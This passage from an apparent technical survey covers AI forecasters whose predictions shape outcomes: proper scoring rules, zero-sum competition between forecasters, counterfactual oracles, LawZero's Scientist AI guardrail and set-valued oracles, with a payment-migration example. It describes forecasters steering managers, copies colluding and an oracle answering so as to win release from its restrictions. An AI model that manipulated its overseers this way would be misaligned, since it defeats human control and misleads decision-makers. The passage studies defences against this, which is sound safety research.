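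The method has a serious drawback for rollouts because it can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended plan's expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule that works whatever the expert believes can also strictly reward honesty about anything else in the outcome forecast. A reward for getting other details right would make the expert favour plans whose details are easy to predict. In their example, the best plan has many equally likely outcomes, while another plan is certain to end badly. An expert rewarded for forecasting the outcome accurately would recommend the second plan.

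The manager therefore gets a trustworthy recommendation and a single number, but no assurance about the 1,400 transactions in the queue or the 300 faulty records, which were the reason to show her a rollout.

Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution. If the manager knows that the expected utilities of any two plans differ by more than some amount, say 0.1, she can add an accuracy bonus of up to 0.1. The bonus is too small to make a worse plan attractive, and it strictly rewards an honest forecast for the approved plan. But she must know the gap before she reads the forecasts, and it may be tiny when two plans are about equally good.

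Someone also has to measure the manager's utility. She only has to value the outcome that occurs, not every possible outcome. But if the forecaster's payment depends on her report, the forecaster gains from anything that makes the report more favourable. Hudson warns that the approach can fail when an outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or her ability to report it. For example, a plan that loses transactions without her noticing may leave her more satisfied than one that visibly delays them.

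Such a scheme can include several experts, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that in general none of them can be allowed to profit if the project fails. This rules out rewarding a model whenever a plan it criticised goes badly, if that model can also influence which plan the manager chooses.

They also describe a case where dividing the work between two experts helps. One expert knows the best plan, recommends it and is paid in proportion to the result. The other forecasts the outcome of that plan for an ordinary Brier score. The second expert has no reason to misreport, because its forecast can't change the decision. Under approval by rollout, however, the manager uses the forecast to decide whether to reject the plan, so the second expert can influence the decision.

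### Forecasting a result the manager already has

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, separate the forecasters' scores from the decision. The decision-maker keeps some evidence about the plans secret, and the forecasters predict that evidence, called a proxy, instead of the eventual outcome. She scores their forecasts against the proxy, then chooses the plan that looks best. Since her choice can't affect the scores, the forecasters have no reason to influence it.

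The payment company could rehearse each plan on a test system, keep the results secret and ask the forecaster how likely each rehearsal was to have passed. Suppose a rehearsal passes two times in three if the real plan would succeed and one time in three if it would fail. For a plan with success probability q, the chance r that the rehearsal passed is then

r = 1/3 + q/3,

so the manager can recover q as 3r − 1. A forecast of 50% for the migration's rehearsal means a 50% chance of success, and a forecast of about 42% for the weekend switch means 25%.

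The calculation also shows that a weak proxy magnifies errors and shrinks the penalty for misleading the manager. An error of five percentage points in r becomes an error of fifteen points in q. To make a 50% chance of success look like 20%, the forecaster only has to lower r from 50% to 40%. The Brier penalty for doing so is 0.01, compared with 0.09 if the manager could score the forecast against the real outcome. A small outside stake in the decision would be enough to outweigh this smaller penalty.

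Wang and Pfeiffer tested the idea in a simulation with two possible actions and three learning agents. The agents and the decision-maker each received a signal about one of the actions, and each signal was correct two-thirds of the time. After about five million steps, the decision-maker chose as well as a statistical model that had direct access to all the signals. During those steps, she also had to learn what the forecasts implied about the real outcomes. A manager replacing a single payment system would not have repeated rounds in which to learn this and would have to know it in advance.

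One suggestion for a decision-maker who has no evidence of her own is to take a signal from one of the agents. She can pay that agent a share of the results and let the others forecast its signal. Alternatively, she can ask two agents for their signals, reward them for agreeing, and penalize blind agreement, using earlier tasks to calculate the penalty. Both versions fail if the agents collude.

Even with a reliable proxy, the forecaster has an incentive to predict only what the proxy measures. A forecaster scored on its predictions of rehearsals gains nothing by learning how customers, the bank or the night shift will behave over the next six months. The method works best when early evidence closely tracks the final result, but then the manager may not need a long rollout.

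### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps the real outcome and the manager's freedom to choose the best plan, but adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster receives its own score minus its rival's. With n forecasters, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other n − 1 forecasters,

where s is an ordinary strictly proper score, pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for the plan that went ahead and q is the truth. The payments always add up to zero.

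With two forecasters and the Brier score, forecaster 1 expects

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The term −q(1 − q), which made predictable plans attractive, appears in both scores and cancels. In effect, the rival's score estimates how hard the plan was to predict. Hudson's method needs only one trial for such an estimate, while Boeken and colleagues need at least two.

The manager also needs a rule for when forecasts disagree. In Hudson's main result, the manager uses the more favourable forecast for each plan and then approves the plan that looks best. The table applies this rule to the payment example, in which the true chances of success are 50% for the migration and 25% for the weekend switch. Each pair of forecasts lists the migration first.

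| Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Plan approved | Forecaster 1 expects | Forecaster 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% (honest) | 50%, 25% (honest) | Migration | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Weekend switch | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% (honest) | Migration | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 50%, 51% | 50%, 51% | Weekend switch | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 51% | 50%, 25% (honest) | Weekend switch | −0.07 | +0.07 |

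If both forecasters understate the migration, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth, because the manager believes the more favourable figure and approves the migration, which exposes the other forecaster's error. If both overstate the weekend switch, either can gain 0.07 by correcting its figure, because the manager still believes the rival's 51% and the switch still goes ahead. Neither pair of false forecasts is therefore an equilibrium, in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecast.

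Hudson's general proof follows the same steps. In any equilibrium, every forecaster's expected score is zero. If some forecast made a plan look better than the best plan is, or made the best plan look worse than it is, some forecaster could expect a score above zero by reporting the truth. So in every equilibrium the manager approves the plan she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for it are honest.

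Two forecasters are not enough without the subtraction. If each received its own Brier score and both understated the migration, each forecaster's expected score would be −0.19. If one switched to the truth, the migration would be approved and that forecaster's expected score would fall to −0.25, so both would do better to leave the false forecasts in place.

Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this result whatever the manager's preferences must take the zero-sum form, apart from an added term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. A developer is therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

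The manager has more freedom in combining the forecasts. With two forecasters, she can average them if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others. She can also pick a forecaster at random and follow its forecasts.

Competition also makes long lists of conditions easier to handle. In Hudson's search procedure, the manager splits the options in half, asks what would happen if she continued the search within each half, and discards the worse half. Choosing among the 24 combinations in the payment example would take at most five comparisons. If a forecaster can predict which option she will finally choose, she needs only one comparison, between that option and all the rest.

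### What the competition experiment found

In Hudson's experiment, networks forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. Networks trained without any safeguard learned to steer the simulated decision-maker. Hudson also trained networks with two versions of the zero-sum reward. One scored each network against a frozen copy with identical forecasts. The other randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts and scored these against each other.

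Both versions became more accurate about the chosen action and across all eight actions. The decision-maker's utility kept rising and ended higher than with ordinary training. Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the chosen action, so a company that checked forecasts only for the plans it approved would have preferred the worse forecaster.

In a second experiment, Hudson began with networks that had already learned to steer the decision-maker's choice. The version with two different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more completely than retraining the networks so that their influence on the choice no longer affected the updates. The version with identical copies did no better than this retraining, because it changes the networks in almost the same way. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of forecasters and the way the decision-maker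 combined forecasts.

The environment was artificial. A random network generated the true probabilities, and the simulated decision-maker had fixed preferences over numbered actions and didn't have to understand anything. In the main runs, it also had some chance of choosing any action, so accuracy about unpopular actions was rewarded more than it would be with a manager who always approves the best-looking plan. The experiment is good evidence that the zero-sum reward works as a training method in small networks, but it doesn't show how large language models would behave when they write rollouts for people.

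### Rejected plans and unequal knowledge

Hudson's main guarantee is weak for rejected plans. A forecaster gains nothing by misreporting them, but usually loses nothing either. The only check is a rival, who can exploit a sufficiently bad forecast by overstating how well the rejected plan would do, getting it approved and winning the comparison. In the payment example, this check fails under the Brier score. A forecaster could give the weekend switch a 0% chance of success, and its rival would have to claim more than 50% to get the switch approved, which is further from the true 25% than 0% is. Under the logarithmic score, the rival could exploit any forecast below about 8%.

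The manager can get strict honesty about more plans by choosing partly at random. Chen and colleagues' method requires her to include every plan in the draw, but Hudson's doesn't. Under certain conditions on how she chooses, she can limit the draw to plans she would be willing to carry out if she knew the truth, and the forecasters are then honest about all of those, so she never has to risk the plan that would destroy the customer records. Hudson also considers a rule under which the manager always carries out a plan the forecasters disagree about. In theory this makes them honest about every plan, but if their forecasts were slightly noisy, she would end up carrying out plans more or less at random.

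The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. When their knowledge differs, a forecaster can again gain by steering the manager's decision. Suppose forecaster 1 knows the truth, while forecaster 2 mistakenly gives the migration 40% and the weekend switch 45%. If forecaster 1 is honest, the manager approves the migration and forecaster 1 expects to gain 0.01. If it understates the migration as 20%, the highest forecasts she sees are 40% for the migration and 45% for the switch. She then approves the switch, and forecaster 1 expects to gain 0.04, because forecaster 2's error is larger for the switch.

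Hudson considers this less of a worry when both forecasts come from one model, and the networks whose forecasts differed slightly did not become dishonest. Using copies of the same model is therefore the natural way to meet the assumption, but the copies might be able to coordinate.

### Whether copies could coordinate

Two copies can't both raise their scores by colluding to mislead the manager, because one copy's gain is always the other's loss. Under ordinary accuracy rewards, however, two forecasters both score better if they steer her towards a predictable plan.

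But the copies also do no worse by coordinating on false forecasts. In the table, both forecasters have an expected score of zero whether they are both honest or both give the same false figures. The argument for honesty depends on one forecaster departing from the false figures while the other keeps to them. Two copies of a model that receive the same information may always give the same answer, in which case this never happens.

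A small outside incentive could then determine what the copies report. Suppose each copy gains 0.05 if the manager approves the weekend switch, perhaps because its training also rewarded finished tasks and the switch finishes sooner. If only one copy overstated the switch, it would lose 0.07 to the other and gain 0.05, so it would do better to be honest. If both overstated it, neither would lose anything to the other and each would gain 0.05.

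Whether this happens depends on how the model arrives at its forecasts. Hudson's training holds one copy fixed while it adjusts the other, so it rewards a network for beating its copy and pushes it to forecast differently. A more capable model that chose its forecasts by working out their likely scores might take into account that its copy would reach the same conclusion. Hudson's small networks could not reason this way, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that such a model would behave well.

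The company could add a third forecaster from another developer. If this forecaster reports the true probabilities, it won't lose on average, and two copies that misreport the approved plan in the same way will lose to it. But a model from another developer will probably have been trained on different data, and differences in knowledge allow a forecaster to profit from steering.

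## Forecasters with no stake in the outcome

Most scoring methods are meant to keep a forecaster from gaining anything by influencing events, even though its forecasts will still influence them. Some researchers instead want to change how developers build and train the forecaster, so that the consequences of its answers never affect what it learns.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

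In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, which learns to answer as if nobody would read the answer. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a very capable system could always find some answer that would lead its users to release it from its restrictions. They wanted a design that would not reward the system for giving that answer.

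Whenever somebody asks a question, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Usually the operators shut the system down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. Occasionally they never see the answer, and an automatic scorer waits for the outcome and works out the reward. With F for the quantity in question, o for the answer, S for a strictly proper score, and I equal to 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, the reward is

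R = I × S(F, o).

Only answers that stay hidden are scored, and these can't change F. The usual proof that honest answers score best therefore applies again, and the best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. Operators can add up the scores for several questions, so the method could in principle cover a whole rollout.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, a forecast of 6 was correct if it stayed hidden, but publishing it raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast had to be 10.5 to come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

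The idea doesn't require a reward. Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it also works for a plain sequence predictor.

A company that approves plans by their rollouts must carry out some plans without review if it hides some of the forecaster's answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Similarly, if the payment company moved its customers in 200 batches and hid 5% of the rollouts, about ten batches would go ahead without anyone reading the forecasts. The forecaster could not steer the manager's choice for those batches, but it would also learn nothing about plans that she never chooses without a forecast.

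*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers disappear only in the system's planning model. The company could then read every rollout, but it would have no real hidden episodes for testing whether the system correctly predicts what happens when nobody reads its answers.

Hiding an answer also fails if the information gets out some other way. A manager who can't see a rollout will want to ask again, perhaps in different words. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could then base its answer on how people would react to the second's. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would follow such a rule. They also describe two AI companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast leaves out its own influence but accounts for the other's published forecast.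 The only stable pairs of forecasts are fixed points, so the problem of choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts returns.

Heitzig (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. The answer describes a world where nobody reads it, but the person who asked does read it. If the outcome depends on what that person comes to believe, the answer is wrong for the world they are in, as it was for the company whose profit rose to 7.8.

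A forecast of what will happen if nobody reacts to it is more useful for some decisions than for others. A manager deciding whether to call in extra engineers can use one, because she wants to know what she would be preventing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes a similar point about future risks, where the best forecast is one that people prove wrong by acting on it. Such a forecast is much less useful for judging a plan that succeeds only if customers expect it to.

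### Separating facts from what people say

The Scientist AI design is meant to produce a forecaster that can predict the effects of its own answers without favouring any of them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as resting on intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

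*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, starting with the training data. A language model trained to continue human text learns to imitate people who are persuading, boasting or protecting themselves, and might pick up their goals. To avoid this, the Scientist AI pipeline would rewrite every source as a true statement about the world. Direct measurements, computer outputs and mathematical proofs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of which source said it and when.

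Suppose the supplier of the new payment system advertises that its copying tool never loses a record. The training data would include that the supplier said so. The claim itself would be a separate statement, whose truth the predictor has to judge from all the evidence, including test logs and other customers' complaints. The manager could then get an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, instead of the kind of answer a supplier would write.

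Few texts state plain facts in this form, so the predictor might never learn to answer such questions well. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second model, the Explainer, which suggests unobserved statements that could account for the evidence. When a source makes a claim, one of the Explainer's suggestions must be that the claim is true. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and learns from how well they explain the data. One fact about the tool could explain hundreds of separate complaints, so training should favor a predictor that represents the fact itself. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that needs testing.

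The ideal predictor would start with a broad set of prior beliefs, P₀, and update them on a fixed dataset of n records, Dₙ, using Bayes' rule:

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ).

The result, called the posterior, is a set of probabilities determined by the prior and the data. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so developers train a neural network, Q, to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call Q "honest" if its answers agree with the posterior, so an honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

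### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep Q from gaining a stake in events. No part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor based on what its released answers cause, or on what anyone predicts or hopes they will cause. If a forecast turns out well or badly, developers can record this in a later dataset and train a new predictor on it, but they can't use it to adjust the current one.

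Bengio and colleagues' rule excludes reinforcement learning and also selecting forecasters by their accuracy in use. Suppose the payment company trains five versions of a forecaster, uses each for a few months and keeps the one whose forecasts came closest to what happened. No training step has rewarded influence, but a version that steered managers towards predictable plans would have an advantage in the comparison. Under the rule, the company would have to choose between the versions using only the original data. Experiments are needed to find out whether this kind of feedback does teach models to steer.

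Besides this practical rule, they give a mathematical one. If a reshuffling of future events leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. Training therefore can't favour one future over another when the prior doesn't distinguish between them.

In their example, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. If the forecast chance of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, the actual chance equals it, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A forecaster could keep a record that would look perfect and still bring the marker to position 10, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was left of 10 and 25% whenever it was right of 10.

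A predictor that obeys the symmetry can't do this. Left and right are interchangeable in the prior, so if it pushes the marker right at −5, it must push it left equally hard at 5, whereas reaching 10 requires pushing right at both. It could still hold the marker at 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They also acknowledge that the mathematical rule is hard to check from outside and that its exact relation to the practical rule is unsettled.

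### The guardrail

A program that Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold decides what to do with the predictor's answers. It may also contain an ordinary AI agent that proposes actions. The central check, as Bengio describes it in *Introducing LawZero*, is whether the agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm. If so, the system rejects it.

The formal version compares two futures, one in which the system releases an answer and one in which it withholds it. Designers first specify a harmful event, H. The predictor estimates the probability of H in each future, and the guardrail calculates

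Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. With α = 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, since Δ is about 0.70. It would allow one that raised the risk from 50% to 51%, where Δ is only 0.04. Log-odds make the guardrail strict about rare harms and lenient when the harm is already about as likely as not.

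The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is the safe option. If the company's old payment system is close to failing, rejecting every migration plan could be the most dangerous choice. Bengio and colleagues note that such cases need a separate analysis and that an agent needs a cautious default action.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, place the predictor in a larger system. When an agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Depending on how these estimates compare with the system's thresholds, the system can let the agent proceed, require more checks, ask a person or choose a safer alternative. A manager would review only the plans that the predictor sent to her, so she might never see a plan whose harm it underestimated.

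### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

A predictor that ends up accurate could still have been dangerous partway through training, or training might have stopped too early. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the chance that the predictor is dangerous at any point in training. They call a predictor dangerous if, with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers.

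They sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. Within each band, some fraction of randomly initialised predictors are dangerous. Let R_shell be the largest such fraction in any band, and let C_bad be the most by which training can multiply the fraction within a band. If νₜ is the distribution of predictors after t steps of training, then

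νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

After training, the dangerous fraction of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the fraction across all bands can't be higher. This bound is useful only if both quantities are small. To illustrate with invented figures, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can raise that fraction at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

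Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot gradually damaging the mental health of 100 users, which would require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

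The theorem doesn't assume independence, and errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A single misunderstanding of how people come to depend on a chatbot could lead a predictor to make all 10,000 errors. In the technical appendix, Bengio and colleagues recognise that dangerous predictors might be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is therefore best taken as an illustration of the argument rather than an estimate.

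They argue that C_bad is small because nothing in consequence-invariant training directly rewards harmful effects. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a contrary argument. The model that best predicts the data may be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. If so, training for accuracy could favour goal-directed predictors even if no one rewards their goals.

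Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor of this kind would still have to misjudge harm in a coordinated way, which would increase its loss. They require questions about harm to make up a substantial share of training, because otherwise a predictor could be badly wrong about harm with almost no increase in its loss.

Researchers can't calculate R_shell or C_bad directly, but they could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though finding none would not prove it.

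The guardrail needs its own assumption, because many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the effects added together, the risk would go from 1% to about 60%, even though each answer was well below a threshold of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk within A_safe if the predictor matched the ideal posterior. Anyone deploying such a system would have to check that assumption for the specific harm and period.

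### What the safety argument leaves out

The bound covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden goals or from coordinated errors that look like them. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, deliberately misleading questions, interactions among several predictors, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They claim only a partial answer to the problem of latent knowledge, which is that a system's internal workings may contain information that never appears in its answers.

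For the manager, the most important limitation is that the theorem does not cover honest mistakes. If the training data contain no switch on a holiday weekend, even the ideal posterior might underestimate the risk, and a single outage can happen without a coordinated series of errors. The theorem therefore gives her no assurance about the figure she is most likely to rely on. It is meant to make large, sustained harms less likely, such as an AI system escaping human control.

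The design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data pipeline must do but give no algorithm for it, and they would not start from an existing language model. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presented their work as a formal safety case, but that case is for a design and does not come from testing a system. Lu and Bengio still wrote of "design requirements" later in 2026, and in November Be Giant said researchers were building the system.

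### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

A predictor with no preferences still has to output something when several forecasts would prove correct. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating a released forecast as an intervention, meaning an action that changes what happens afterwards but provides no new evidence about the past. The predictor can estimate the risk of an outage if the system releases a figure of 10%, and again for 20% or 30%. A released forecast q is consistent if

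q = Q(outage | the system releases q).

This is the fixed-point condition again, applied to the predictor's own estimates. The scaffold looks for a fixed point after training, using criteria that people have written down and can audit, so training doesn't require the predictor to find one. The scaffold may pick the fixed point with the lowest predicted harm if there are several, or the forecast closest to consistent if there are none.

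In the bank-run example, a newspaper could predict either a 10% or a 90% chance of a run and be correct. A scaffold instructed to minimise harm would print 10%, which is probably what the depositors would want. It would also be steering them, although openly and by a rule that others could inspect. People with different interests would write different rules.

Heitzig proposes taking away the system's choice among self-fulfilling forecasts by having it report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In one example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10% would discourage everyone and come true. A forecast of 90% would attract money and effort and also come true, and so would 80%, though only precariously. Whichever figure the system announces, it makes a decision about the founder's future that her question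 gave it no grounds to make.

The set has to meet a condition, or the system could always answer "between 0% and 100%". It isn't enough to require that the probability resulting from the announcement lie somewhere in the set. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass that test, and neither is contained in the other, so the system would still have to choose. Heitzig observes that people who receive a set may also settle on part of it and act on that. Let f(C) now be the probability of success after people act on a set C. The stronger condition is

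C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from acting on one of its subsets. One subset is the empty set, which represents no answer, so the set always includes the probability of success without a forecast.

The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set of this kind exists, even if people's reactions jump. To look for it, the system starts with the probability that would result if it gave no answer. It then adds the result of announcing that figure, then the results of announcing each combination of the figures so far, and continues until nothing new appears. In some cases it also has to add the limits that the figures approach.

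Heitzig applied this to the start-up, assuming a 40% chance of success without a forecast. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few isolated figures above that, up to 40%. It excludes 80% and 90% because, when people start at 40%, each announcement makes them more pessimistic, so they never reach the optimistic outcomes. If the designer also requires the set to include each individual forecast that would come true, the set becomes 10% to 90%.

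A system restricted to unbroken ranges gives a simpler answer if three further conditions hold: a higher forecast never lowers the result, reactions to single figures contain no jumps, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the figures within it. The range then goes from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that people would reach if they kept asking and reacting. If depositors reacted this way and the chance of a bank run without a forecast were 59%, the newspaper would print "10% to 59%". If that chance were 61%, on the other side of the tipping point, it would print "61% to 90%".

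Heitzig's rule therefore leaves the system no choice between forecasts, but the answer still depends on the system's estimates. A two-point error in estimating what happens without a forecast could replace a reassuring range with an alarming one. The system must also estimate reactions to announcements it never makes, and no outcome will show whether those estimates were right. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Designers also make choices, such as whether to include every forecast that would come true.

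Heitzig regards the method as complementary to Scientist AI and suggests it as one of the criteria a scaffold could use. It would suit questions where people disagree about which outcome is better. But if everyone wants to avoid a bank run, neutrality seems a weak reason for refusing to favour the forecast of calm.

### Whether a range helps the approver

In the earlier staffing example, no single forecast is correct. Any figure above 15% brings in extra engineers, who cut the risk of an outage from 20% to 8%, while a figure of 15% or less leaves the risk at 20%. The table compares several ways of choosing what to tell the manager. If she is given a set of figures, she is assumed to call in the engineers when any of them is above 15%.

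| Rule for choosing the forecast | Forecast released | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected Brier score | Just above 15% | 8% |
| Closest to being consistent | 15% | 20% |
| Lowest predicted harm | Any figure above 15% | 8% |
| Smallest self-consistent set | 8% or 20% | 8% |
| Separate forecast for each staffing level | 20% without the engineers, 8% with them | Correct for whichever she chooses |

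Two criteria that Bengio and colleagues would allow lead to opposite results. The forecast closest to being consistent is 15%, which is only five points too low but leaves the engineers at home. The forecast that minimises harm brings them in, but it is at least seven points too high. An auditor could approve either rule without noticing its effect on staffing.

The self-consistent set contains the two correct figures but doesn't show the manager that her decision determines which one applies. Separate forecasts for each staffing level do show this, so they are more useful whenever there are few enough conditions to list. A set is more useful when the outcome depends on something nobody can specify in advance, such as the mood of thousands of customers.

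Even a wide range can be enough to choose a plan. If the weekend switch has a risk of 8% to 20% and the gradual migration 4% to 6%, the migration is safer however people react, and the manager only has to decide whether it is worth the extra cost. If she would accept any risk below 25%, she can approve either plan. Heitzig suggests a similar rule for a guardrail, which would proceed, abstain or defer the decision based on the upper end of the range. It might allow an action with a harm estimate of 1% to 3%, but ask a person to decide if the estimate were 1% to 40%.

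The founder can't use a range of 10% to 90% to decide whether to start her company. She can learn from it that success depends heavily on what people come to expect, so she might try to secure her investors' commitment before she begins. But she could easily mistake the range for a sign that the system has very little information. Unlike an ordinary margin of error, which more data would narrow, this range would stay just as wide even if the system predicted everyone's reactions perfectly.

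She might also take the midpoint of the range, which would be a mistake. In Heitzig's model, announcing 50% leads to a 42% chance of success. Announcing the whole range leads to about 41%, but if the system then announced 41%, the chance would drop to about 32%.

The method is harder to use on rollouts because they contain many connected predictions. Heitzig extends it to several quantities by enclosing the possible answers in a shape with flat sides, which face directions from a fixed list. For three quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 under the general bound takes a list of about 47 million directions. Special cases may need far fewer, but the manager would still have to understand a three-dimensional region of possible outages, lost transactions and costs before she could approve the plan.

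## Does training produce stable forecasts, and are stable forecasts safe?

Counterfactual oracles and Scientist AI are designed to keep training from teaching a forecaster to steer outcomes. Whether developers need such unusual designs depends on what ordinary training does. The proofs that misreporting improves a forecaster's score assume that the forecaster finds the report that will score best after people react to it. Most machine learning instead fits a model to existing data, which in theory often leads to a forecast that is still correct after people react to it.

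### Stable and optimal forecasters

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave these two results their names. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later used the same main title for their survey.) Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model, ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a case z, and D(θ) for the cases that arise when people use the model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible

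PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the forecasts and the cases, so a model can lower its loss by steering the cases as well as by forecasting them better. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the cases that the first one brought about. This comparison holds the cases fixed, so a model can't do better in it by influencing them.

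Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical company that moves its customers in batches, half of which contain old records. Without forecasts, 70% of the batches with old records and 30% of the others would need manual repairs. Staff look harder for faults where they expect them, so a forecast shifts the actual rate by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. The forecasting model has one adjustable number, θ, and predicts 50% + θ for batches with old records and 50% − θ for the others.

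If μ is the original distance from 50% (here 0.2) and ε is the strength of the influence (also 0.2), the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

| Model | Forecast for batches with old records | Share that then need repairs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to records from before any forecasts | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

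The stable forecast is a fixed point. The optimal model exaggerates by almost seven percentage points. This exaggeration leads staff to treat the two kinds of batch more differently, which makes the results easier to predict. That gain outweighs the loss of accuracy.

### Why retraining tends towards a correct forecast

Companies whose data keep shifting usually fit a new model to recent cases, put it into use and repeat. Suppose the company starts with the 70% forecast in the table. It finds that 74% of the batches need repairs, so its next model forecasts 74%, the one after that 74.8% and the next 74.96%. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 75%.

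Retraining does not push these models towards 83.3%, because the fitting step treats the recorded repairs as fixed. The earlier calculation of the best-scoring report had one term that rewarded moving the report closer to the truth and another that rewarded using the report to change the truth. Retraining uses only the first term, which is zero when the forecast is correct.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

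ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most the cases can shift per unit change in the model. The curvature γ is the least that the loss curve bends upwards. A strongly curved loss has a sharp minimum, so a small change in the data can't move the best-fitting model far. The smoothness constant β is the fastest the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the batch example, β and γ both equal 2, so this factor is ε, or one fifth.

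Retraining can fail if any of these conditions does not hold. If the loss has no minimum curvature, retraining may never settle, even when forecasts only weakly influence outcomes. It can also fail when the reaction to a forecast is abrupt. In the earlier staffing example, a forecast above 15% brings in engineers, who cut the risk of an outage from 20% to 8%. A company that always retrained on its latest results would forecast 20%, then 8%, then 20% again, and would be wrong every time.

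Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also prove that, for losses with enough curvature, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε. A forecaster therefore has little to gain by steering outcomes when its forecasts have little influence.

Retraining can still lead to a bad result when several forecasts would come true. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both correct, and 60% is a tipping point. If a newspaper covered many such banks and kept retraining its model, it would end up at 10% after starting slightly below 60%, and at 90% after starting slightly above. The model would not be steering anyone, yet a small initial error would decide whether the banks survived. (The influence near 60% is too strong for the convergence condition to hold.)

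### Abrupt reactions and strong influence

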